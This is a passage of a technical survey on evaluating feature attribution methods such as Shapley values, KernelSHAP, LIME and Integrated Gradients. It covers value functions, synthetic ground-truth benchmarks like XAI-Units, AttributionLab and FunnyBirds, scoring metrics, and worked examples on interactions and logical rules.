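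| Method | $2a + 3bc$ | Sum (output 5) | $abc$ | Sum (output 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (2, 3, 3) | 8 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Unweighted linear fit | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 5 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 5 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 5 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 |

The gap widens quickly with more features. For a product of ten features that are all 1, ablation gives each feature 1 and the Shapley value gives 0.1. The unweighted fit gives about 0.002, because only one of the 1,024 masks has a nonzero output. An unweighted fit on random masks could easily miss such an interaction altogether.

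### Estimating Shapley values

The exact formula requires the output for every mask, and 30 features have more than a billion masks. Software therefore estimates the values in one of two main ways.

The older approach switches the features on one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over many orders. In the example, the order $a, b, c$ gives (2, 0, 3) and the order $c, b, a$ gives (2, 3, 0). Each order assigns the product's full contribution of 3 to either $b$ or $c$, and the average scores of $b$ and $c$ both approach 1.5 as the number of orders grows.

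KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. A mask with $|S|$ of the $d$ features on gets the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

The weight is infinite when no features or all features are on, so the linear model has to match the real output exactly at the reference and at the input, which guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression includes every mask and has no penalty.

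With three features, the six masks that keep one or two features all get the same weight, 1/3. The fit therefore differs from the unweighted one only because it must match the function exactly when all features are kept and when none are. For $2a + 3bc$, this requirement changes the intercept from −0.75 to 0 but doesn't change the slopes. For $abc$, it raises each slope from 1/4 to 1/3.

With more features, the weights also matter. For ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask with one or nine features on, but only about 0.0014 to a mask with five on. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to masks close to the full input, while KernelSHAP's also does so for almost empty masks, which show what a feature does on its own. Ablation never measures this.

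Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates for the same number of model runs, especially with a lasso penalty.

### What it means for a feature to be off

So far, a feature that is off has taken its value from a single reference input. The rule that fixes the output for each set of known features is the value function, and SHAP usually relies on data instead of one reference. Two rules are common:

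$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the input's values for the known features, $X$ is a random row of the data, and $X_{\bar S}$ is that row's values for the other features. The marginal rule keeps the known features fixed, fills in the rest from random rows, and averages the outputs. The conditional rule averages only over rows whose known features match the input. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give the same result only when the features are independent.

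Suppose again that half the data is at (0, 0, 0) and half at (1, 1, 1), so the average output is 2.5. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains that marginal Shapley values are the average of the values computed with each data row as the reference. Here they are (1, 0.75, 0.75), the same as the GradientSHAP scores.

The conditional scores are (0.83, 0.83, 0.83). Once one feature is known to be 1, the other two must also be 1, so the expected output jumps from 2.5 to 5. The first feature in an order therefore gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. The three scores are equal even though the formula $2a + 3bc$ treats $a$ differently from $b$ and $c$.

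The conditional rule can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses, such as body mass index in Chen and colleagues' experiment. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is 1/4, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Its marginal value is 0, because changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output.

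Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is the right one for explaining a model. Explaining a model means asking what it would output if someone set some inputs by hand, and setting one input this way doesn't change the others. The inputs alone determine the output, so it doesn't matter how the features influence each other in the outside world.

The objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. In the example, it needs the model's output at (1, 0, 0), although the three values are equal in every row of the data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output at such points has little practical relevance, and that scores based on it can mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

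Conditional values have their own practical problem, because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that these values are highly sensitive to sparse data. If a patient's exact blood pressure appears only once in a dataset, matching on it leaves a single row, so blood pressure alone seems to determine the prediction.

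Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if "correct" means faithful to the function, including at unusual inputs, but crediting $x_2$ is not a mistake if "correct" means statistically related to the label.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but computed it with the marginal one, which approximates the conditional rule by assuming that features are independent. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal rule now dominates and that the most widely used packages rely on it. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast version for tree-based models, also use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

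For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. Even a feature with a large weight therefore scores zero when its value is average. A test that uses $w_jx_j$, the score relative to an all-zero reference, as the correct answer would count this as a failure, although the software has computed the marginal Shapley value correctly.

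There are other rules besides these two. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that replace absent features in different ways, such as with fixed values, uniform random values or rows with a particular prediction. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but having an explanation made the reviewers more confident.

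## How a task with a known answer is built and scored

Researchers build tasks with known answers in four ways. They can run the attribution method on a formula, set a network's weights by hand, train a network on data with a planted feature, or remove one part of the input and measure how a trained network's output changes. A formula leaves the least doubt about what the model computes, but it is least like the models people use.

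### Explaining the formula itself

In the simplest construction, the designer writes a formula, chooses some inputs, works out the correct scores by algebra, and runs the attribution method on the formula instead of a trained model. The earlier formula $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with its unused third feature, can be used this way. In an early example, *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) wrote correct explanations as equations. They built three datasets this way and used them to evaluate LIME.

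Explicit rules can replace the formula. Guidotti built an image classifier that labels a grid of coloured cells positive if it contains one fixed pattern. The pattern's pixels are the correct explanation, because nothing else affects the output. Such a classifier has no useful derivatives, so it can test LIME or KernelSHAP but not Integrated Gradients.

The formula doesn't always determine the correct scores, because it doesn't include a rule for dividing the credit for a product such as $3bc$ between $b$ and $c$.

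Some designers use the formula's weights as a shortcut for the correct scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who proposed a synthetic ground-truth framework, object that this gives the same set of scores for every input, whereas LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions.

### Setting a network's weights by hand

A hand-built network computes a known formula using the layers of an ordinary neural network, so gradient-based methods can run on it too. The usual building block is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, two of these units can reproduce any number, and a layer of them can compute a weighted sum exactly.

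XAI-Units, the test suite by Lee and colleagues, has seven generators of tabular data, each paired with a hand-built network that shows one kind of behaviour. One network computes a weighted sum. In others, features cancel each other, interact, combine by a logical rule, or matter because their value is zero. Lee and colleagues also train an ordinary network on each dataset, which shows whether a method's errors persist when the weights are learned.

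Lee and colleagues calculate most of the correct scores by setting features to zero and recording the change in output. For a weighted sum, this gives each feature a score of $w_i x_i$. When two features interact, their scores depend on which one is set to zero first. Suppose a feature $x$ has the value 2, and a switch $c$ sets its weight to 3 when on and 1 when off. With the switch on, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues set $x$ to zero first, which lowers the output to 0, so $x$ scores 6. Turning off the switch then changes nothing, so $c$ scores 0. In the opposite order, $c$ would score 4 and $x$ would score 2.

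The task with cancelling features uses the opposite order. If $x$ would add 4 but a switch cancels it, the output is 0. Turning off the switch first raises the output to 4, so the switch scores −4. Removing $x$ then lowers the output back to 0, so $x$ scores 4. Both orders are defensible. Setting the weights by hand establishes how the network computes its output, but the designer must still decide how interacting features share the credit.

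Logical rules need different treatment because their inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and zero is neither. When an AND or OR is true, Lee and colleagues compare the input with an all-false input and divide the change in output equally among the features that differ. An AND of three true inputs outputs 1 instead of −1, so each input scores 2/3. In an OR with a single true input, that input scores 2. The researchers define no correct scores for longer logical formulas or for a network whose slope changes abruptly, and instead use indirect checks, such as how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly.

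Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a larger network by hand, for images. Each image has four patches, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. It does this in three stages:

1. A detector checks every pixel for each target colour.
2. An accumulator, made of convolutional layers like those in ordinary image networks, adds up the matching pixels for each colour.
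3. A softmax, the usual final step of a classifier, turns the counts into probabilities.

The detector relies on a small circuit of ReLU units that checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

The function $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ therefore leaves 1 only when $x$ is exactly 5. A colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so the detector runs three such checks, adds the results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three numbers match.

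The correct score is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, which raise its probability, −1 for pixels of the other patch colours, which raise a competitor's count, and 0 for background pixels. The signs are right, but the equal sizes are a simplification. Suppose the winning colour has 10 pixels, the second 9 and the third 2. Adding one pixel of the second colour would lower the winner's probability by 0.23, about 750 times as much as adding one of the third.

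Zhang and colleagues also added a mode that imitates how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels in the detector switch on for any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and feed into the accumulator through random connections. A method that blacks out pixels then gets erratic outputs, as it might with a real network. The researchers can turn this mode off to measure how much of a method's error comes from unfamiliar inputs.

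The main doubt about hand-built networks is whether results on them carry over to trained ones. Training tends to spread a computation over many units, while a designer uses as few as possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from failures. If people recommend a method for all image networks, failure on one is a counterexample. Passing the test shows only that the method works on the network tested.

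### Planting a feature and training a network

The third construction uses an ordinary trained network and controls the data instead. The designer adds a feature that predicts the label, such as a watermark on every image of one class, trains a network, and checks that it is accurate. The designer then assumes that the correct attribution falls on the watermark.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the planted feature. To show this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the objects separately, it was always right with the edge objects but right only half the time with the central ones, which is no better than guessing. A test whose known answer included both objects would have penalised an attribution method for correctly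 ignoring the central one.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier test with photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The test's designers had shown that a network could succeed using the background alone, and concluded that attributions should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Since either clue was enough, nobody could tell from the dataset how the network combined them.

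Their solution is to make the original clues unreliable, so that no network can succeed without the planted one. For a two-class dataset of X-rays, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original image content can now expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.
2. Change the images to match the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive.
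3. Train a network and check that its accuracy exceeds the limit from the first step.
4. Run the attribution method and measure how much of its attribution falls on the altered region.

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin flips, so the medical content of the X-ray doesn't predict them. A network that is right 95% of the time must be using the watermark, because a network that ignored it would reach even 60% accuracy on 200 test images only about 0.3% of the time.

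With $r = 0.7$, an accuracy above 70% still proves that the network uses the watermark, but the network may also use the medical content. The correct split between them is then debatable, so the cleanest tests use $r = 0.5$.

A network can also use the absence of a mark. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and an attribution method that highlights the empty top would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed, whichever one the image received, and call this the joint effective region.

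The procedure shows which region the network gets its information from, but not which pixels in that region it uses. A network might recognise a watermark from one letter. Scoring can therefore fairly penalise attribution outside the region, but should not require a high score for every pixel inside it. The procedure also tests a network trained on altered labels rather than the one intended for deployment. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their attribution method on a network that must use a known feature, and then apply it to the real one.

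Lee and colleagues use trained networks for their image and text tasks. Their images show a shape or a dinosaur on a textured background, and the correct region is the object plus a three-pixel border. The background helps the network classify the image only in the imbalanced version of the task, because in the balanced version every object appears equally often on every background.

For text, they fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in a prompt. The correct attribution for that reply falls on the trigger word. They also trained a second version to respond to the trigger more reliably, but this damaged its other abilities. It solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original model.

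Researchers can also address doubts about a ground truth by comparing it with an existing attribution method. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) describes synthetic images with an exact importance for every pixel, and reports that these values were very similar to LIME's. The agreement offers some reassurance, but a ground truth checked against LIME can no longer test LIME independently.

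### Removing a part cleanly

The fourth construction also uses a trained network but doesn't assume which features the network should have learned. The designer removes one part of the input and takes the drop in the network's output as that part's correct importance. Unlike the deletion test, this method can avoid unnatural images, because a designer who generates the images can produce the same scene without the part and include such scenes in the training data.

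*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a set of computer-generated cartoon birds for tests of this kind. The researchers designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which can form 2,592 different birds. They picked 50 combinations at random as the classes and generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The body is the same in every class and always stays in place.

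Some training images show birds with one or more parts missing. Such a bird may fit several classes, so its training label gives equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts. The network therefore learns to handle incomplete birds, and removing a beak during the test produces a kind of image it has already seen in training.

To test an attribution method, Hesse and colleagues add up its scores within each part. They then remove the parts one at a time and record how much the network's score for the correct class drops. The method is graded by the rank correlation between these sums and drops, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so only the order of the parts matters, not the size of the method's scores.

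Removing one part at a time misses redundancy, as ablation does. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Redundancy is common in their dataset because the 50 classes are spread so thinly over the 2,592 combinations. With classes drawn at random, a bird without its tail still fits only one class about 86% of the time, and the figure is higher for each of the other parts. An ideal network could therefore often remain certain of the class after losing any single part. The drops measure how much a network relies on each part when the other four are present, which is narrower than the part's overall importance.

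Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they turn each bird into a white silhouette on black and remove a part by setting its pixels to black. Classes that differ only in colour become identical, so the team keeps one from each identical group, leaving 47 of the 50.

For time series, they trace the silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing, they delete it from the image and trace the outline again, measuring from the original centre. This keeps the distances comparable. They argue that it also ties each time step to the same place on the bird, but removing a wing can change the length of the outline and shift later points to different time steps. The change in output may then reflect this shift as well as the missing wing.

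Tables have no parts to delete, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues restrict each feature to steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1, and define its importance as the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step. The altered row is always valid, and the method requires no reference input. However, it measures the network's sensitivity to a small change, much as a gradient does, rather than the effect of removing the feature.

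This construction works even if the network is inaccurate. The time-series classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63. That would invalidate a test that assumes the network has learned the intended features, but here the correct importance comes from the network itself, including its mistakes.

### Mosaics and comparisons between networks

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 tests of this general kind for images. Most of them train a network to recognise whether an element is present, then check whether the attribution falls on that element. Three set the elements' importance or sign in advance, and only FunnyBirds measures importance by removing elements. The review also includes two designs that don't fit neatly into the four constructions.

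Five of the 16 tests use a mosaic or a similar fixed layout. In a typical mosaic, the designer puts several real photographs in a grid, say two dogs and two cats, and uses the attribution method to explain the network's score for "dog". The attribution should fall on the dogs. The test works on an existing network without retraining. But a cat photograph can also affect the score for "dog", because a network may treat a cat as evidence against a dog. Rao and colleagues therefore modified the networks so that the photographs couldn't influence each other's class scores. Hesse and colleagues also warn that a grid of photographs may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

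The other design compares two networks. Yang and Kim pasted objects into scenes, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The object should get more attribution in the first network than in the second. The designer doesn't need to know the exact correct scores, but still has to establish that the networks use different parts of the image.

### Measuring the distance from the right answer

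The choice of score depends on whether the ground truth is a list of numbers or a mask, which only marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $g_i$ is its correct value.

With exact values, the simplest score is the mean squared error over all $d$ features:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (a_i - g_i)^2$$

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on both sign and size, so a method that gets every proportion right but doubles every attribution does badly. Lee and colleagues use it for most of their tabular tasks. For the task in which some features add the same amount to every class, they have only a mask, so they use the mask error, which is the mean squared attribution of the irrelevant features.

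The most common score for masks is the share of attribution inside the mask $M$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |a_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |a_i|}$$

One score is the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask of relevant pixels. Researchers have used several names for it, including Attr%, Focus and relevance mass accuracy. A perfect score is 1. The score should be read against the size of the mask, since evenly spread attribution scores 0.4 if the mask covers 40% of the image. It also doesn't detect omissions, so a method that puts all its attribution on one relevant pixel and misses the other thousand still scores 1.

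Lee and colleagues score their image tasks by the share of attribution inside the mask. For the trigger-word task, they divide the trigger word's signed attribution by the sum of the positive attributions only, so the score is negative if the word's attribution is negative.

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scored features that are in the mask. It depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. Precision and recall measure false alarms and omissions separately. Precision is the fraction of selected features that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant features that are selected. Zhang and colleagues weight each feature by its attribution in both measures, then combine the two into an F1 score, which is low if either is low.

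Three other scores treat the attributions as a distribution. The tester makes all values non-negative and divides each set by its total, which gives attributions $p_i$ and correct values $q_i$ that each add up to 1.

- Distribution similarity adds up the overlap, $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 if they have no feature in common.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i / p_i)$, and 0 is perfect. It grows without limit as the attribution of a relevant feature approaches zero, so software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.
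- Earth mover's distance treats the attribution as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape it into the correct pile, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Zero is perfect. Attribution one pixel outside the mask costs little, while the share inside the mask counts it as a complete miss. The score needs a meaningful distance between features, which pixels and time steps have but table columns usually don't.

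These scores can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose the correct distribution over four neighbouring time steps is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). Method A returns (0.6, 0.399, 0.001, 0) and method B returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The similarity of A is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.001 + 0 = 0.901, and that of B is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8, so A is better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of A is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.399} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} = 0 - 0.086 + 0.461 = 0.375$$

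The same calculation gives 0.174 for B, so by this score B is better.

| Score | Perfect value | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.005 | 0.015 | A |
| Share inside the mask (first three steps) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Distribution similarity | 1 | 0.901 | 0.8 | A |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | 0.099 | 0.5 | A |
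| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.375 | 0.174 | B |

Method A gets the largest feature exactly right but almost misses the third. Method B is less accurate overall and assigns importance to an irrelevant feature, but it misses no relevant ones. A user looking for every feature that influenced a loan decision might prefer B, while one who only wants the main reason would prefer A.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use distribution similarity and Kullback–Leibler divergence in their extension of FunnyBirds. For images and time series, they add a version of the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the attributions separate relevant positions from randomly chosen ones. A random heatmap scores about 0.5 and a perfect one close to 1. Like top-k overlap, this AUC depends only on the ranking of the attributions.

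Several of these scores ignore the sign of the attributions. If a feature raised the output by 3 and a method gives it −3, the share inside the mask does not change. The three distribution scores do not change either if the tester takes absolute values first. Only a score that keeps the sign, such as the mean squared error, can detect this mistake.

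## Additive functions, interactions and logical rules

A weighted sum, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, is the easiest function to explain because each feature adds the same amount whatever the values of the other features. Relative to an all-zero reference input, that amount is $w_ix_i$, and ablation, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all return it.

Lee and colleagues included this case in XAI-Units, their suite of hand-built networks. They ran seven versions of attribution methods from the Captum library on networks that compute a weighted sum of ten features. Six of the seven had a mean squared error of 0.000. LIME with a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients, had an error of 0.005.

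On networks trained on data from the same formulas, the errors ranged from 0.001 to 0.006. These networks' predictions only approximated the formulas, with a mean squared error of 0.006, so even a perfect attribution for them would differ slightly from $w_ix_i$.

### Sums of curves and products

Carmichael and Scheirer tested harder functions. They generated 2,000 formulas from random operations such as squares, logarithms, sines and products, and discarded 16 that gave invalid outputs. Each formula is a sum of terms, such as $x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3x_4$, and a term can combine up to three features. The formulas had 2 to 1,024 features, up to 95% of which had no effect on the output. Carmichael and Scheirer drew the feature values independently between −1 and 1, then ran LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods.

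To avoid dividing the credit for a term such as $x_3x_4$, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the attributions of the features that share the term and compare the sum with the term's value. A method can therefore divide the product in any way and still get a perfect result. They measure the error with cosine distance, which compares the proportions of the scores, and Euclidean distance, which also reflects their size.

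The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. KernelSHAP was the most accurate and returned explanations for 91% of the formulas. LIME returned them for only 39%, usually because it altered inputs to values for which the formula had no valid output. LIME's average error seems to fall as features are added, but only because it returned no explanations for the harder formulas.

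KernelSHAP's growing error must come from estimation, not from interactions alone, because exact Shapley values would have had no error on any of these formulas. The exact Shapley values of $x_3$ and $x_4$ always add up to the value of $x_3x_4$ minus its average over the data, and Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back. With hundreds of features, KernelSHAP can try only a tiny fraction of the masks, and Carmichael and Scheirer also summarised the background data as 100 cluster centres. They partly blame the methods' assumption that features are independent, but the features in the synthetic data were independent.

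LIME can fail even on an additive function, which has no interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer turn a LIME slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's value, which is exact only for straight lines. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0.5$, the true contribution is 0.25. The slope there is 1, so a LIME fit close to the input gives $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

The gap between KernelSHAP and LIME was also large on real data. Carmichael and Scheirer trained two additive models on each of three datasets, which covered house prices, criminal defendants and credit applicants. One model added up smooth curves and the other added up the outputs of small neural networks. KernelSHAP's average cosine distance was at most 0.003 on all six models. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 and was higher on the model made of curves for every dataset.

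One of the neural networks predicted house prices in Boston partly from the share of Black residents in an area. KernelSHAP tracked how this feature changed the predicted price. LIME got only the average contribution right and missed how it varied between areas, so it would have misled someone checking the model for discrimination.

KernelSHAP was less accurate on small images of handwritten digits, with a cosine distance of 0.049. In its worst explanation for these images, some contributions had the wrong sign.

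### A switch that changes a weight

The way a test divides the credit for an interaction can determine which method wins. In one task, Lee and colleagues pair a number with a switch that changes the number's weight. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Hand-built networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 |
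| Shapley values from random orders | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME with lasso | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Most of the Shapley error of 0.073 on the hand-built networks reflects a disagreement about how to divide credit between inputs, although the results make the gradient-based methods appear perfect and the perturbation-based ones poor. In the earlier example, $x$ is 2 and its switch $c$ raises its weight from 1 to 3. Lee and colleagues treat (6, 0) as the correct scores for $(x, c)$ because they set $x$ to zero first. The Shapley value averages these scores with those from the opposite order, (2, 4), and returns (4, 2).

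Those scores add up to 6 and divide the interaction evenly, yet the test assigns each an error of 2. A more precise calculation wouldn't help, because even exact Shapley values would have a nonzero error.

Integrated Gradients also has no general advantage on interactions like this. If a model computes $x(1 + 2c)$, the slopes for $x$ and $c$ both average 2 along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Multiplying them by the distances, 2 and 1, gives (4, 2), the same as the Shapley values.

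Integrated Gradients scored 0.000 because the switch evidently counts as on in the hand-built networks along almost the whole line between its two settings, so $x$ has a weight of 3 throughout and gets all 6 units. The evidence is that input times gradient also had no error, which is possible only if the output is flat with respect to the switch when the switch is on.

A network is trained only on rows in which the switch is 0 or 1, and its output need not jump between those values. On these networks, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.084, about the same as the Shapley error of 0.074, given that each varied by about 0.07 between trials. Input times gradient had a larger error, as expected from the smooth formula $x(1 + 2c)$, for which it returns (6, 4) and so gives the switch 4 units instead of 0.

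KernelSHAP's error on this task is about 0.055 higher than that of the method that samples random orders. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so the difference must come from KernelSHAP's poorer estimate, not from how Shapley values divide credit.

### A squared term

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also divide credit differently on a smooth function. The output of $f(x, y) = xy^2$ rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). Changing only one feature leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients divides credit for a product in proportion to the exponents, so it gives 1/3 to $x$ and 2/3 to $y$.

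Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, use this term as a test and take 1/3 and 2/3 as the ground truth. They call the Shapley value's even split a "permanent, irreducible bias". Their method cuts each feature's change into small steps and treats every step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. With one step per feature it gives 1/2 each, and with 50 steps it gives 0.333 and 0.667. They prove that for smooth functions the method converges to the Integrated Gradients split. The test therefore confirms that the calculation works, but not that this split is right.

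Neither split is more correct, because both depend on how someone chose the columns of the table. Suppose a box has height $x$ and a square base with side $y$, so its volume is $xy^2$. If the table stores the area of the base, $z = y^2$, instead of $y$, the formula becomes $xz$. Integrated Gradients then gives 1/2 to each feature, so the score for the base falls from 2/3 to 1/2 although the box is the same. The Shapley value gives the base 1/2 in both tables. But if the table stores the length and width of the base separately, the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each of the three features, so the base gets 2/3 in total.

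The choice of split affects a minority of real cases. Belahcen and Mussard compared the two splits on 138 loan applicants whom a model had scored as poor risks. They explained how a set of changes to each application would raise the score. For 17 applicants, the choice of split changed the features' order of importance.

In a model of heart disease, the split changed cholesterol's share of one interaction from 0.0034 to −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive value a sign error. But the model is a set of decision trees, which their convergence proof doesn't cover, and nobody knows the correct value.

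### AND and OR

AND and OR are easier to score because their inputs play identical roles. For an AND of three true inputs, the output changes from −1 to 1. The Shapley value splits this change of 2 equally, giving each input 2/3, because each is equally likely to be the last one switched on. These values match the correct scores that Lee and colleagues use, so any error in estimating them is also an error relative to the correct scores.

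| Method | AND, hand-built | AND, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME with lasso | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Input times gradient | 0.094 | 0.066 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
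| KernelSHAP | 0.355 | 0.187 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

For comparison, a method that gave every input a score of zero would have an error of about 0.09 if each of the ten inputs were true or false at random. On the hand-built networks, LIME's error was only somewhat smaller than that, and KernelSHAP's was almost four times as large. The error of 0.010 for Shapley values from random orders is small enough to be sampling noise.

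Lee and colleagues suggest that LIME and KernelSHAP do badly because they fit linear models to functions that are far from linear. This is plausible for LIME, since an unweighted linear fit gave each feature an attribution near zero in the earlier example of a ten-feature product. It is less plausible for KernelSHAP, because Lundberg and Lee proved that its linear fit returns exact Shapley values when it includes every mask. KernelSHAP more likely did badly because it used too few of the 1,024 masks.

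Input times gradient scored 0.094 on the hand-built AND networks, about the same as assigning zero to every input. A logical rule is flat almost everywhere, so the slope at one point often gives no information about how the output would change if an input switched from true to false.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its formula is $x + y - 2xy$. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and changing either input would raise it to 1.

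With (0, 0) as the reference input, the Shapley value of both features is zero. Switching on either feature first raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching on the other then lowers it back to 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its two contributions cancel. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because the derivative with respect to $x$ is $1 - 2y$, which falls from 1 to −1 along the straight line from the reference input and averages zero.

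The scores are different if absent features take random values instead. Suppose all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely. The expected output is 1/2 when neither feature or only one is known, and 0 when both are known. Each feature therefore contributes 0 when it is added first and −1/2 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is −1/4.

| Method at (1, 1) | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
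|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Ablation, reference (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Unweighted linear fit, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, uniform background | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over the four references | −1/4 | −1/4 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1) have the same output, so a complete method's scores must sum to zero, and symmetry then makes both scores zero. But a user would be wrong to conclude that the features don't matter, since changing either one alone can reverse the output.

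At (1, 0), the reference (0, 0) gives $x$ a score of 1 and $y$ a score of 0, although changing $y$ would also reverse the output. The uniform background gives each feature a score of 1/4.

With three inputs, exclusive-or outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two inputs leaves the expected output at 1/2, so only the last input revealed changes it. Each input's Shapley value is 1/6 when the output is 1 and −1/6 when it is 0.

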